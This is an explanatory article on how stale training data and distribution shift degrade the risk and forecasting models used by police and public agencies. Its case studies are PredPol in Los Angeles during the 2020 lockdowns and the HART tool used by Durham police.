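# Automated Decisions by Police and Public Agencies in Crises, and the Problem of Stale Training Data

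## How a model built on past data goes wrong in a crisis

Police forces, courts, prisons and welfare agencies use statistical models to help decide where to send patrols, whom to investigate and who receives money or support. The models learn from training data, which are past records such as arrests, benefit claims, exam results and surveys of damaged buildings. They work only while current conditions resemble those in the records, and a pandemic, an earthquake or an abrupt change of policy can change conditions within days. Training data are stale when they no longer describe the conditions in which an agency uses the model. Stale data are only one reason such systems fail, and outsiders can easily mistake other faults for stale data.

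### What the systems do

Some models forecast events, such as the number of burglaries in a district next week. Others score people or cases, for example by the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or that a claim is fraudulent. Agencies then use these forecasts and scores to allocate scarce resources. *Bridging the Gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2023), a review of machine learning in government, lists tax audits, child protection, early warnings in schools and the profiling of job seekers among the uses. A common rule is to rank everyone by score and intervene for as many people at the top as the budget allows. The Austrian employment service instead used a model to sort job seekers into three groups by their risk of long-term unemployment, gave priority to the middle group and limited the other two groups' access to its programmes. Who gets help therefore depends on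 the allocation rule as well as the score, and an agency can change the rule overnight without changing the model.

Software can act on a score without human review, for example by freezing a payment when the score passes a limit. More often, a caseworker, judge or officer sees the score and may disregard it, though how often they do so varies. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite studies of people who distrust a model's advice and of people who rely on it too heavily. In one study of a child-welfare hotline, less experienced call workers relied on the score more than senior staff did. It is therefore hard to tell how much a score influences decisions just from a rule that a human must make them.

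### Training, testing and the threshold

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) sets out the usual steps in building a model. A fraud model for a benefits agency can illustrate them. The agency gathers closed claims. Each claim has features, which are facts known when it came in, such as the age of the bank account or the number of claims from one address. It also has a label, which records whether investigators found fraud. Developers then split the claims into three parts. On the largest part, the training data, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights until its predictions fit the labels. Developers use a smaller part to compare versions of the model. They hold back the rest, the test data, until they have finished, and then measure how well the model predicts the labels of claims that were not used to build it.

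The model typically outputs a probability, so someone must still choose the threshold, the score at which the agency acts. Two measures of the result are recall (the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags) and precision (the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent). A lower threshold catches more fraud but usually stops more honest claimants too. How to balance missed fraud against wrongly stopped claims is a policy choice, and moving the threshold changes who gets flagged even when the model and the world stay the same.

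Developers test a model on held-back data to check that it has not merely memorised its examples. This doesn't show how the model will handle change, because the test claims usually come from the same years, offices and application forms as the training claims. A good score is evidence about other cases from that past, and about next month's cases only if next month is similar. Suresh and Guttag point out that nothing guarantees that the population on which an agency uses a model will match the one on which developers built and tested it. In their example, data that described Boston 30 years ago probably do not describe it today.

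### How the patterns change

A distribution shift is any difference between the statistical patterns in the training data and those in the data the model is used on. Different researchers had given the same idea half a dozen names, so Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues tried to standardise the vocabulary in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012). Their definitions use the features x, the outcome y, and the probabilities that link them.

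In an *input shift*, also called covariate shift, the mix of cases P(x) changes while the chance of the outcome for a case with given features, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that courts often adopt a risk tool as part of a wider bail reform. The reform itself changes which defendants come up for a decision. The model's predictions may still be right for each type of defendant, but many defendants are now of a type that was rare in its training data.

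In a *base-rate shift*, the outcome becomes more or less common, so P(y) changes. In the strict version, the features typical of each outcome, P(x|y), stay the same. In a recession, for instance, more job seekers than usual, as a share of the total, stay out of work for a year, but they look much like the long-term unemployed of earlier years.

*Concept shift* is a change in the relationship between the features and the outcome. A gap in someone's work history may predict poor job prospects in a normal year but almost nothing after a lockdown has closed every restaurant in the city. Policy can also cause concept shift without any disaster. Suppose an employment office has always given one group of job seekers extra coaching, so its records show them finding work quickly. A model trained on those records will rate the group as low-risk. If the office then withdraws the coaching because of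 that rating, the rating becomes wrong. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered concept shift the hardest kind of shift that researchers had tackled. In a crisis, the mix of cases often changes too, and they thought that combination was so hard that it was impossible to solve at the time.

A *recording change* is a change in how events are recorded, whether or not the events themselves change. Florida's schools closed on 16 March 2020. Baron, Goldstein and Wallace, in a paper summarised by The Journalist's Resource, estimated that the state received about 15,000 fewer allegations of child maltreatment in March and April than past trends implied, a drop of 27 per cent, and traced most of it to the closures. *Reporting of child maltreatment during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic in New York City* (2021) starts from the same mechanism, that children had less contact with mandated reporters (teachers,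 doctors and other professionals who must by law report suspected abuse). A child-protection agency that retrained its model on those months would have been using worse data than before, and would have lowered its risk estimates just when fewer adults were watching.

These changes can also happen together. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, observed during the pandemic that government measures were changing both what models of COVID-19 deaths were meant to predict (how many people fell ill) and the data they used (how many people got tested). Most of the models that worked predicted only five days ahead.

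### One hundred thousand claims

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims, of which 10 per cent are fraudulent. Its model flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones. That makes 8,000 correct flags and 4,500 wrong ones, so the model's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 64 per cent. The cases that follow change one thing at a time.

| Situation | Frauds flagged | Honest claims flagged | Precision |
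|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud at 10%, wrongful flags at 5% | 8,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 90,000 | 64% |
| Fraud falls to 1% | 800 of 1,000 | 4,950 of 99,000 | 14% |
| Fraud stays at 10%, wrongful flags rise to 20% | 8,000 of 10,000 | 18,000 of 90,000 | 31% |

When fraud falls to 1 per cent of claims, perhaps because many newly unemployed people have filed honest ones, the agency faces a base-rate shift. The model still flags the same share of fraudulent claims and the same share of honest claims, but an investigator who opens a flagged file now finds fraud about one time in seven, down from almost two times in three.

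The bottom row shows a concept shift. Honest people who have lost their jobs move in with relatives, open new bank accounts and file several claims from one address, which all used to be signs of fraud. Precision is higher here than in the row above, yet the model flags four times as many honest claimants as in the ordinary year. An agency that looked only at precision would wrongly conclude that the row above does more harm, and one that tracked only recall would see no difference, because recall is 80 per cent in every row.

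The two failures also differ in how easily an agency can repair them. For a pure base-rate shift, *Shift Happens* (2021) describes a correction by Bayes' theorem that needs no retraining. It multiplies the old odds for each case by the ratio of the new overall odds to the old ones. In the example, the overall odds of fraud drop from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of eleven. A flagged claim used to have odds of 8,000 to 4,500, or about 1.78 to 1. Dividing by eleven gives odds of 0.16 to 1, which is the 14 per cent in the table. The agency must know the new fraud rate to do this, and it learns the rate only after investigators have closed enough cases, a wait called label delay. No such factor exists for the changed behaviour in the bottom row, because nobody knows in advance how the link between features and fraud has changed.

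Even without a crisis, precision can be low when the outcome is rare. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that American courts use before trial, flags some defendants as a risk for new violent crime. According to NACDL's *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a guide from the US association of criminal defence lawyers, police re-arrested between 8.6 and 11 per cent of flagged defendants on a violent charge within six months of release. The Appeal's *how a tool to help judges may be leading them astray* reported that prosecutors in the Chicago area charged fewer than 1 per cent of flagged defendants with a new violent crime during their release, less than a tenth of the rate in the tool's training documents. A gap that large shows that the documents were a poor guide to local use, but not why. Different defendants, rarer violence or a different way of counting could each explain it.

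### Why a ranking can outlive its probabilities

Precision depends on a threshold, but researchers also judge how accurately a model ranks people across all thresholds, usually by the AUC (area under the curve). *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) explains that a crime model's AUC is the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who went on to offend than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 per cent of the people it gives a 30 per cent risk have the outcome.

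A base-rate shift damages a model's calibration but does not change its AUC. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so it does not depend on how common each kind is. In the fraud example, the correction divides every claim's odds by eleven, so the claims stay in the same order.

In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on one generation overestimated the risk of arrest for a later one. Using data on 1,057 people from a long-running study of Chicago children, they trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24. They then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s, who grew up as arrests in the city were falling steeply. A model with 35 features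 kept most of its ranking accuracy, with an AUC of 0.730 for the older group and 0.712 for the younger. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted and actual risk agree, dropped from 0.99 to 0.64. A young person to whom the model assigned a 50 per cent chance of arrest had an actual chance of about 32 per cent. A simpler model with six classic risk factors did worse on both ranking and calibration, and overestimated the risk of arrest by 89 per cent.

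The ranking did change, however. Montana and colleagues retrained their models on the younger group and compared the people whom the old and new versions placed in the riskiest quarter. On average, the two lists shared 53 per cent of their members. Even for the 35-feature model, whose AUC had barely moved, more than a third of the names differed. Some of that may be noise in a small sample. Their check does not rule this out, because it compared different types of model on the same older group. Still, a steady AUC is weak evidence that a model picks the same people an up-to-date one would.

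The statistical weights differed between the older and younger groups, as did the base rate. Having a first-generation immigrant as caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group but a higher risk in the younger one, so lowering every prediction by the same amount would not correct for the change. In an earlier analysis of the same data, changes in offending and changes in policing each accounted for roughly half of the differences in arrests.

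How much a loss of calibration matters depends on the decision. An agency with 500 places on a programme only needs to know who ranks in the top 500. But a judge who detains anyone above a fixed probability of arrest needs an accurate estimate of that probability. If the estimate is too high, the judge will detain people whose real risk is below the threshold. Neil, Sampson and Nagin argued in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (2021) that errors in the level of risk matter more for criminal justice policy than errors in rank, because the social cost of crime depends on the level.

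Chicago's arrests changed over decades. Such slow change gives agencies time to react, but they do not always do so. New York City's pretrial agency, for example, developed a tool in 2003 to predict missed court dates and used it without an update until 2020. A crisis can bring a comparable change in a few weeks, before agencies have the confirmed outcomes they need for the usual remedies, drift tests and retraining.

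### Stale data, biased data and new uses

Biased data misrepresent what they are supposed to measure, even when they are recent. Arrest data are the standard example, because they record what police did about a crime, and police do not watch all neighbourhoods equally. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) concludes that a risk tool trained on re-arrest will underestimate reoffending in groups that are more common where arrest rates are low. The criminal histories used as inputs are distorted in the same way. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) also calls arrest a flawed measure of recidivism. It finds a bias in the data behind COMPAS, a recidivism tool used in American courts, of about the size that earlier work had found in arrests generally, and treats the match as a strong indication, but not proof, that the bias comes from arrests.

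One test of whether data is stale or biased is whether new records, collected in the same way, would fix the problem. Suresh and Guttag give two hypothetical examples. Adding pictures of women fixes a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, but adding more ratings does not improve a hiring model trained on managers' ratings that mark women down. New arrest records would update the Chicago models but leave the bias in arrests in place. They can even deepen it if police use a model's predictions to send more patrols to a district, make more arrests there, and the model is then retrained on those arrests as evidence of danger. Montana and colleagues found the overprediction within each of the racial groups they studied, which is good evidence that stale data and racial bias are separate problems, though one person can suffer from both.

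Repurposing is the use of a model for a decision other than the one its developers built and tested it for. Fresh data do not fix this problem either, because the model may still be as accurate as ever for its original purpose. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a tool designed to predict future crime that courts then use to help set the length of a sentence. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, notes that such a change of context often turns a system meant to assist staff into one that acts by itself. In an emergency, an agency that must decide thousands of cases in a fortnight will be tempted to use whatever score it already has.

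When such a system fails in a crisis, the role of old data can be judged by comparing the system with a hypothetical model refitted on accurate records from the crisis and otherwise used in the same way. Stale training data caused whatever harm that model would have avoided. The remaining harm has other causes, such as a biased label, a new use, a changed threshold, faulty records, or a decision imposed without notice or any means of appeal.

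## Crime forecasts in American cities during the 2020 lockdowns

About nine in ten American police departments practise hot spot policing, according to a survey cited in *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (Moews, 2025). They send extra patrols to small areas where recorded crime clusters, which they identify by computer from past crime reports. Some have bought software that forecasts where the next day's crimes will occur, such as PredPol, which the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) first contracted for in 2011. PredPol ranks places, whereas the tools used by two British forces scored individuals.

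PredPol's software re-estimated its model every morning using a full year of reports, up to the most recent. When California ordered its residents to stay at home on 19 March 2020, nearly all of those reports dated from a time when shops were open, offices were full and bars were crowded.

### How PredPol ranks places

PredPol's formula comes from seismology, where it describes how an earthquake sets off aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested it with the LAPD and with the police in Kent, England. They divided each policing area into boxes of 150 by 150 metres, about the size of a city block. The expected rate of crime in box n at time t is

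$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

The first term, μ, is the box's background rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days. The sum adds a contribution from each earlier crime in the box, which occurred at time tᵢ. That contribution starts at θω and fades at a speed set by ω. Its total over time is θ, the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off. Criminologists call these follow-on crimes near repeats. For example, a burglar who meets little difficulty on a street may return to it.

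Nobody knows which burglaries are follow-ons, so the software estimates the probability that each crime followed from each earlier one. It then re-estimates μ, θ and ω from those probabilities and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge. During the trials, it did this at 4 a.m. every day, then mapped the 20 highest-ranking boxes for each shift.

An invented example shows how the two terms behave in a lockdown. Suppose a box had 12 evenly spread burglaries in a year, all counted as background, which gives a background rate of 12 divided by 365, or 0.033 a day. Each burglary also adds 0.02 a day at first, and this boost halves every week. If burglary in the box stops when the lockdown begins, the boost from the last burglary has almost gone a month later. The background rate is still about 0.030, because eleven of the twelve months in the data came before the lockdown.

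Now suppose burglars strike on three consecutive days in a box with no history. Its rate jumps to about 0.06, twice that of the old hot spot. If nothing more happens in the new box for three weeks, its rate drops to about 0.015, and the old hot spot outranks it again, despite having had no burglaries for seven weeks. The model therefore reacts to new crime within days, but old crimes can keep a place's rate up for months after it goes quiet. The speed of the reaction also depends on old data, since the software estimates θ and ω from the same 365 days.

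In ordinary times, using a long history of crimes improves the forecasts. Mohler and colleagues ran silent tests, in which officers did not receive the predictions being tested, so that patrols could not affect the result. In the LAPD's Southwest Division in 2012 and early 2013, the software's boxes contained 4.7 per cent of the target crimes and a crime analyst's boxes contained 2.1 per cent. A map of the previous seven days' crimes would have contained 2.9 per cent, and a three-day map 1.8 per cent. Discarding everything from before the lockdown to get rid of stale data would have left the police in late March with little more than a seven-day map.

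The software's boxes also moved slowly. On average, 97 per cent of them reappeared the next day, and 62 per cent were still on the map a month later. How much this mattered in 2020 depends on how and where crime changed.

### What happened to recorded crime

To measure the effect of the lockdowns, researchers need an estimate of how much crime there would have been without them. Newspapers mostly compared one week or one year with another. Ashby (2020) points out in *Initial evidence on the relationship between the coronavirus pandemic and crime* that such comparisons mean little. Even without a pandemic, burglary in the study's 16 large American cities and urban counties rose or fell by more than 18 per cent from one week to the next in an average of 16 weeks a year.

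Ashby fitted a time-series model to the weekly count of each type of crime in each city, using data from January 2016 to 20 January 2020, the date of the first confirmed American case of COVID-19. The models projected past trends, seasonal patterns and the effects of public holidays forward, and Ashby compared their forecasts with the crimes that police recorded up to 10 May. Ashby counted a difference only if the recorded number lay outside the forecast's 99 per cent confidence interval for at least two weeks in a row. Because the forecasts used only earlier data, the differences also directly measure how stale those data had become for predicting a city's total.

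No type of crime changed in the same way in all the cities. Serious assaults, in public or at home, stayed within the forecast range in every city. Home burglary fell to about half the forecast in Chicago, Los Angeles and Memphis, but stayed close to it in Austin, Louisville and Minneapolis. Car theft rose significantly in Austin and Los Angeles and fell significantly in Chicago and Tucson. San Francisco recorded 62 per cent fewer thefts from vehicles than forecast between 9 March and 27 April. The pandemic did not cause every gap between forecast and recorded crime, since car theft in Chicago was already below its forecast range in late January.

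Campedelli, Aziani and Favarin (2020), in *Exploring the Immediate Effects of COVID-19 Containment Policies on Crime*, studied Los Angeles alone. They trained their models on LAPD crime reports from January 2017 onwards and compared the forecasts with the reports for 4 to 28 March 2020. Police recorded 320 cases of shoplifting, 31 per cent fewer than the 462 the model predicted. Theft was 24 per cent below forecast, and overall crime was 15 per cent below.

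| Recorded crime in Los Angeles, against forecast | Campedelli and colleagues, 4 to 28 March | Ashby, to 10 May |
|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting | 31% lower | not covered |
| Theft | 24% lower | not covered as a whole |
| Robbery | 21% lower | no result given |
| Burglary | no significant change | about half the forecast in homes; no significant change elsewhere |
| Car theft | no significant change | significantly higher |
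| Theft from vehicles | not separated | 17% lower (9 March to 27 April) |
| Homicide | no significant change | not separated |

The two studies may seem to disagree about burglary because Campedelli and colleagues counted homes and businesses together. People stuck at home guard their houses but leave their workplaces empty, so residential and commercial burglary could move in opposite directions and partly cancel out. Ashby's data also ran six weeks longer. The finding of "no significant change" in homicide is only weak evidence that the rate held steady. Los Angeles had averaged 0.72 homicides a day, or about 18 over the length of the study period, and the model's estimate ranged from a fall of 79 per cent to a rise of 25 per cent.

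Homicide followed a very different pattern over a longer period. *Changes in Crime Rates During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Meyer, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) combined weekly data from 29 large cities for March to December 2020. Homicide and car theft rose, while robbery and larceny (theft without force or a break-in) fell. Burglary did not change significantly. The rise in homicide began during the spring lockdowns and persisted to the end of the year. Meyer and colleagues could not say how much of the later increase came from the pandemic and how much from the unrest and changes in policing that followed the killing of George Floyd by Minneapolis police on 25 May.

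The yearly counts Moews gives for Chicago show the same split. Homicides rose from 508 in 2019 to 796 in 2020, while thefts fell from 61,680 to 40,223. The city's largest jump in car theft came in 2022, when reports doubled to 21,295. A model trained on the previous twelve months would have forecast too few car thefts that year, even though its training data no longer included any from before the pandemic.

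A drop in a city's total crime matters less for PredPol than one might expect from these figures, because the software picks the 20 top-ranked boxes. If crime fell by a third in every box (a base-rate shift), their order would stay essentially the same and patrols would still go to the highest-risk boxes.

Most of the crimes that fell sharply were not ones PredPol was forecasting. In the Los Angeles trials, it forecast burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, but not shoplifting or robbery. A change in the mix of these target crimes could still have distorted its ranking. With home burglary halved and car theft rising, a map that pooled all three crimes would have given too much weight to streets with a history of burglary and too little to streets where cars were stolen. Ashby suggests that the cars had also moved, from downtown car parks to the streets outside their owners' homes.

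### Whether crime stayed in the same places

Campedelli and colleagues wrote of police software that, if the lockdowns changed crime beyond "mere temporal trends", "predictive models built on millions of past observations may no longer ..." Their own study could not test this, because it counted crimes across the whole city and ignored locations. They also gave the main counterargument, which is that crime clusters in space and time. They saw very little reason to expect containment measures to change that entirely.

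Several of PredPol's developers also thought the disruption was limited. Five of the researchers who had run the PredPol trials co-wrote *Impact of social distancing during COVID-19 pandemic on crime in Los Angeles* (Mohler, Bertozzi and colleagues, 2020), which examined calls to the police in Los Angeles and Indianapolis. One of the five, the UCLA anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham, told reporters that the shifts were "perhaps less substantial than might be expected" (KFI AM 640, 2020). Brantingham had an interest in this conclusion, but Ashby's results for serious assault also suggest limited disruption.

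How well an old crime map predicts new crime depends partly on the kind of hot spot. Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, distinguished chronic hot spots, which persist for years, from temporary ones, which appear and fade, for example during a gang dispute. They tested ten forecasting models on five years of records from Pittsburgh. For chronic hot spots, the most accurate model was one of the simplest, the average number of serious violent crimes in each map cell over the past 12 months. For temporary hot spots, they needed a neural network that used recent crimes and emergency calls to predict departures from a cell's usual level.

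Police then patrolled both chronic and temporary hot spots for a year from November 2017. Patrolled chronic hot spots had 24 per cent less serious violent crime than comparable unpatrolled ones, and patrolled temporary hot spots had 33 per cent less, although patrols prevented more crimes in total at the chronic ones. A department that could no longer predict temporary hot spots would therefore lose some of the benefit of patrols, but it could still use a year-old average to decide which chronic hot spots to patrol.

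That is reassuring only if the chronic hot spots persist. Fitzpatrick and colleagues note that they are most often large commercial areas and the housing next to them, and a lockdown empties commercial areas. Their persistence in ordinary years is weak evidence that they would persist through a spring when the shops and bars that drew both thieves and victims had closed.

Moews grouped Chicago's crime reports from 2001 to 2022 into eight hot spots and followed the mix of crimes in each. In the Loop, the city's central business district, theft's share dropped sharply in 2020 and burglary's jumped. Moews attributes this to there being fewer people to steal from and more empty buildings to break into. If that is right, this is a concept shift like the one in the fraud example, because the same streets had become associated with a different crime.

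However, part of the jump may reflect a fall in theft, which makes up about 80 per cent of the Loop's crime over the whole period. If thefts halve and nothing else changes, burglary's share rises by two-thirds. Moews also drew the hot spot boundaries using all 22 years of data, so the analysis shows how crime changed inside fixed areas but not whether the hot spots moved. Some changes in 2020 were unrelated to the virus. Moews traces part of a rise in arson, especially in the Loop, to the protests after Floyd's death.

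The most direct test of whether locations changed comes from Belgium. *The impact of strict measures as a result of the COVID-19 pandemic* compares emergency calls on each street segment in Antwerp before, during and after the first lockdown. It uses Gini coefficients to measure how unevenly the calls are spread, and a spatial test to check whether they come from the same streets. Both are needed because calls can stay just as concentrated but move to different streets. The pattern did not change significantly, even though the authorities allowed only essential travel, which supports the view that an old map would still have ranked streets fairly well. But emergency calls cover much more than crime, and burglary or car theft might have moved to other streets without significantly changing the overall pattern. Antwerp is also a single city, and its layout and policing differ from those of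 Los Angeles.

Another way to deal with stale training data is to give the model information that changes as fast as people's habits do. In *Deep Learning for Crime Forecasting*, Albors Zumel, Tizzoni and Campedelli (2025) combined crime records from Baltimore, Chicago, Los Angeles and Philadelphia with mobile phone data on the number of visits to shops, restaurants, offices and other places. Their neural network predicted whether any crime would occur in each cell of 0.2 square kilometres during the next 12 hours. This is hard because crime is so rare at that scale. In Los Angeles, more than 99 per cent of cells had none in a given half-day. The visit counts improved the predictions, most of all when the network used only the last two days of data instead of the last fourteen. Combining the visit counts with census data on residents gave the best results in all four cities.

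Such a model could in principle adjust its forecast within hours of a shopping street emptying, whereas PredPol's background rate would take months to adjust. The experiment does not show that the model would have worked in March 2020. The researchers trained the network on the first nine-tenths of data from 2019 to 2023 and tested it on the last tenth, which fell in the second half of 2023. The training data therefore included the lockdown, and the test period contained no comparable shock. A fairer trial would train the model on data up to February 2020 and test it on April 2020.

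Visit counts may not improve forecasts of every crime equally. Meyer and colleagues scored each city each week from 0 to 14 by how far it had reopened its shops, restaurants, places of worship and other sectors. Only larceny rose and fell with the score. The score measures rules rather than movement, but the result suggests that knowing how busy a city was would have improved forecasts of larceny more than forecasts of homicide or car theft.

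### How reports, arrests and patrols changed the data

All of this evidence comes from police records or calls, and the lockdowns changed how crimes got into them. Campedelli and colleagues warn that people who avoided going out may have been less willing or able to report a crime, though Los Angeles accepted some reports online or by telephone, which probably limited the drop in reporting. The researchers also cite anecdotal evidence that police were told to make fewer low-level arrests to keep the virus out of crowded jails. If so, recorded shoplifting would have fallen more than actual shoplifting. Shoplifting probably did fall sharply because shops closed, but nobody can tell from the records how much of the 31 per cent fall was real.

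Scott and Gross (2021), in *COVID-19 and crime*, found that the declines in Chicago, Baltimore and Baton Rouge came from property and statutory crime, not from crimes between people. This pattern is consistent with both a real loss of opportunities to steal and less enforcement of minor offenses, and the totals cannot separate the two.

Studies of domestic violence can reach different results depending on which records they use. Mohler, Bertozzi and colleagues found significantly more domestic violence calls to the police in both Los Angeles and Indianapolis. Campedelli and colleagues, using crime reports from Los Angeles, found no significant change in assaults on intimate partners. Both findings can be right, because many such calls are about disturbances without a physical assault, and the study of calls ran into the second half of April. But victims shut in with an abuser may also be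 unable to report assaults, while neighbours who are home all day may hear more and call more often. *Domestic violence calls for police service in five US cities* reports that calls under the stay-at-home orders rose by 48 per cent in Chicago and 3 per cent in Los Angeles, and fell by 5 per cent in Philadelphia. A police department that forecast demand from calls would have drawn a different conclusion from one that used crime reports.

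Police patrols also change the records, with or without a pandemic. PredPol's only input is the record of incidents, some reported by the public and some discovered by officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) argues that the software in effect predicts where someone will report or discover an incident, which may not be where crime occurs. Because the software refits its model every morning, offences that officers find in its boxes one day can raise those boxes' ranking the next. Through this feedback loop, two streets with equal crime can receive increasingly different rankings because one of them was patrolled first.

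Patrols can also lower recorded crime by deterring offenders. In the Southwest Division, the share of crimes inside the software's boxes was 4.7 per cent when officers did not have the map and 3.9 per cent when they did. The difference is consistent with deterrence but small enough to be chance. PredPol's equations leave out police intervention, so they treat a box that is quiet because a patrol car keeps visiting the same as one that has become safe.

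The strength of the loop depends on the type of crime. Victims report most burglaries and car thefts, so patrols have little effect on whether those crimes are recorded. Patrols have far more effect on records of drug possession or disorder, which may go unrecorded unless an officer is present. A lockdown that cut minor arrests would have weakened the loop for those offences while it lasted. It would also have changed recording practices twice, when arrests fell and when they rose again, and a model trained on data spanning both changes would have treated each as a change in crime.

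### Los Angeles drops PredPol

To properly test whether the lockdowns made PredPol's maps stale, researchers would need to compare the share of crimes inside its boxes before and after March 2020, using days when officers did not receive the map. They would also need a comparison map from a model fitted to lockdown data, since even a perfect forecast might capture fewer crimes if crime had become more scattered. PredPol's published trials ended in 2013. None of the lockdown studies described above measured the accuracy of a forecasting system that police were using, so the evidence for or against stale maps in 2020 remains indirect.

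Los Angeles used PredPol too briefly during the lockdown to show much about whether its forecasts became less accurate. In a memo dated 15 April 2020, 27 days after the stay-at-home order, the police chief, Michel Moore, ended its use immediately. At the rates of the 2012 trial, the Southwest Division would have had about 230 target crimes in those 27 days, and about 11 of them would have occurred inside the software's prediction boxes. With so few, even a large drop in accuracy would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

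Moore gave a financial reason for the decision. According to BuzzFeed News, the memo cited the city's financial crisis, the pandemic and a freeze on new contracts. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes Moore calling it a hard decision and citing projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars".

Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition did not believe this and credited his group's campaign, which had opposed the software because of its effect on the communities it sent police to. The group had organised a letter from 450 academics the previous October. Internal audits had also suggested that the department struggled to measure PredPol's effect on crime even in normal years. In the statements that BuzzFeed News published, neither Moore nor Khan claimed that the lockdown had made the forecasts worse.

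## Risk scores at two British police forces

Durham Constabulary, in the north-east of England, and Avon and Somerset Police, in the south-west, gave risk scores to people rather than places. Models at both forces became less accurate for reasons unrelated to a declared emergency. The evidence is clearer for Durham's tool, because researchers tested it on two later groups of suspects.

### Durham's tool

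In 2016 Durham police began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to forecast whether people they arrested would offend over the next two years. A high-risk rating predicted a serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence, a moderate rating only lesser offences, and a low rating none. Custody officers could overrule the tool. The rating affected who could join Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that let suspects avoid prosecution if they completed it. *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, by Fair Trials, a group that wants such tools banned, reports that suspects with a moderate rating were eligible and those with a high rating were not.

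HART is a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Urwin (2016) reports in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* that it has 509 trees and uses 34 facts about each suspect, most of them about criminal history. Its developer, Geoffrey Barnes of the University of Cambridge, used records of about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012, and grew each tree from a random part of them. Each tree votes for high, moderate or low risk, and the suspect gets the rating with the most votes. Durham thought the worst error was to give a low rating to someone who then committed a serious offence, so Barnes built the model to overstate risk in doubtful cases.

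Urwin, a senior member of Durham's staff, wrote the thesis under Barnes's supervision. It compares the model's estimate of its own accuracy with its results on all 14,882 custody events from 2013.

| | Estimate from 2008–2012 data | Test on 2013 data |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings that were correct | 68.5% | 62.8% |
| Serious offenders whom HART rated high (recall) | 72.6% | 52.8% |
| High ratings followed by a serious offence (precision) | 48.5% | 33.8% |
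| Low ratings followed by no offence | 75.6% | 78.6% |
| Custody events followed by a serious offence | 11.2% | 11.9% |

The error that Durham feared most still occurred in under 1 per cent of all cases. But HART gave a moderate rating to someone who went on to commit a serious offence in 4.9 per cent of cases, up from 2.3 per cent. Under the Checkpoint rule, those people would have been eligible to avoid prosecution.

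### How much of the decline came from age

Urwin suggests that offending had changed, so the model was applying older patterns to "a reoffending environment that was rather different." The charts show that violent and sexual offences made up a growing share of Durham's recorded crime from 2013, but they cannot distinguish more offending from better recording. A change in the base rate cannot explain the result, because serious reoffending was only slightly more common than before and a change in the base rate alone would leave recall unchanged.

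Some of the decline probably reflects an original estimate that was too high. The 68.5 per cent figure came from testing each tree on custody events left out of that tree's sample. Because police arrest some people repeatedly, a left-out event could belong to someone whose other arrests had helped to build the tree, which makes prediction easier than it is for a stranger. Urwin also cites a 2012 test by Barnes and Jordan Hyatt of a similar model for Americans on probation. Its accuracy fell by 8.3 percentage points on records almost ten years older than its training data, while HART's fell by 5.7 points on records from the next year. If the time gap were the main cause, accuracy should have fallen far more over almost ten years than over one. The two populations differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive, but it suggests that the 2013 result is weak evidence of stale data.

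A later trial gives better evidence, because it and the 2013 test both used suspects from after the training period. Barnes followed people whom Durham had taken into custody between September 2016 and October 2017. Thompson (2022) reports in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* that HART's ratings were correct 53.8 per cent of the time, nine points below the 2013 result, and custody officers' forecasts 52.2 per cent. Fair Trials compares HART's figure to flipping a coin. This is too harsh, because HART chooses among three ratings, but rating everyone moderate would have been correct for 48 per cent of the 2013 cases.

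The age of the training data may not account for all nine points. An early sample from the trial left out juveniles, so the mix of suspects may have differed. If Checkpoint worked, it would also have made some forecasts wrong by preventing the offences they predicted.

One figure in Thompson's report seems to contradict the decline. According to the report, HART gave a high rating to 89.8 per cent of those who returned to custody for a serious offence, and officers gave one to 81.2 per cent. These percentages can hardly be recall. In the early sample, officers rated only about 7 per cent of suspects high, which is too few to include four-fifths of those who went on to a serious offence, since about 12 per cent of custody events in 2013 preceded one.

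Custody officers were unlikely to notice that HART was getting worse, because they often disagreed with it from the start. When the tool rated a suspect high risk in that early sample, officers independently gave the same rating only 10 per cent of the time.

### Why Durham stopped

Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. The force cited the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model to meet ethical and legal requirements. Thompson's report of the decision does not mention the pandemic. Fair Trials, however, says the force used HART until 2021, assessing 12,200 people a total of 22,265 times.

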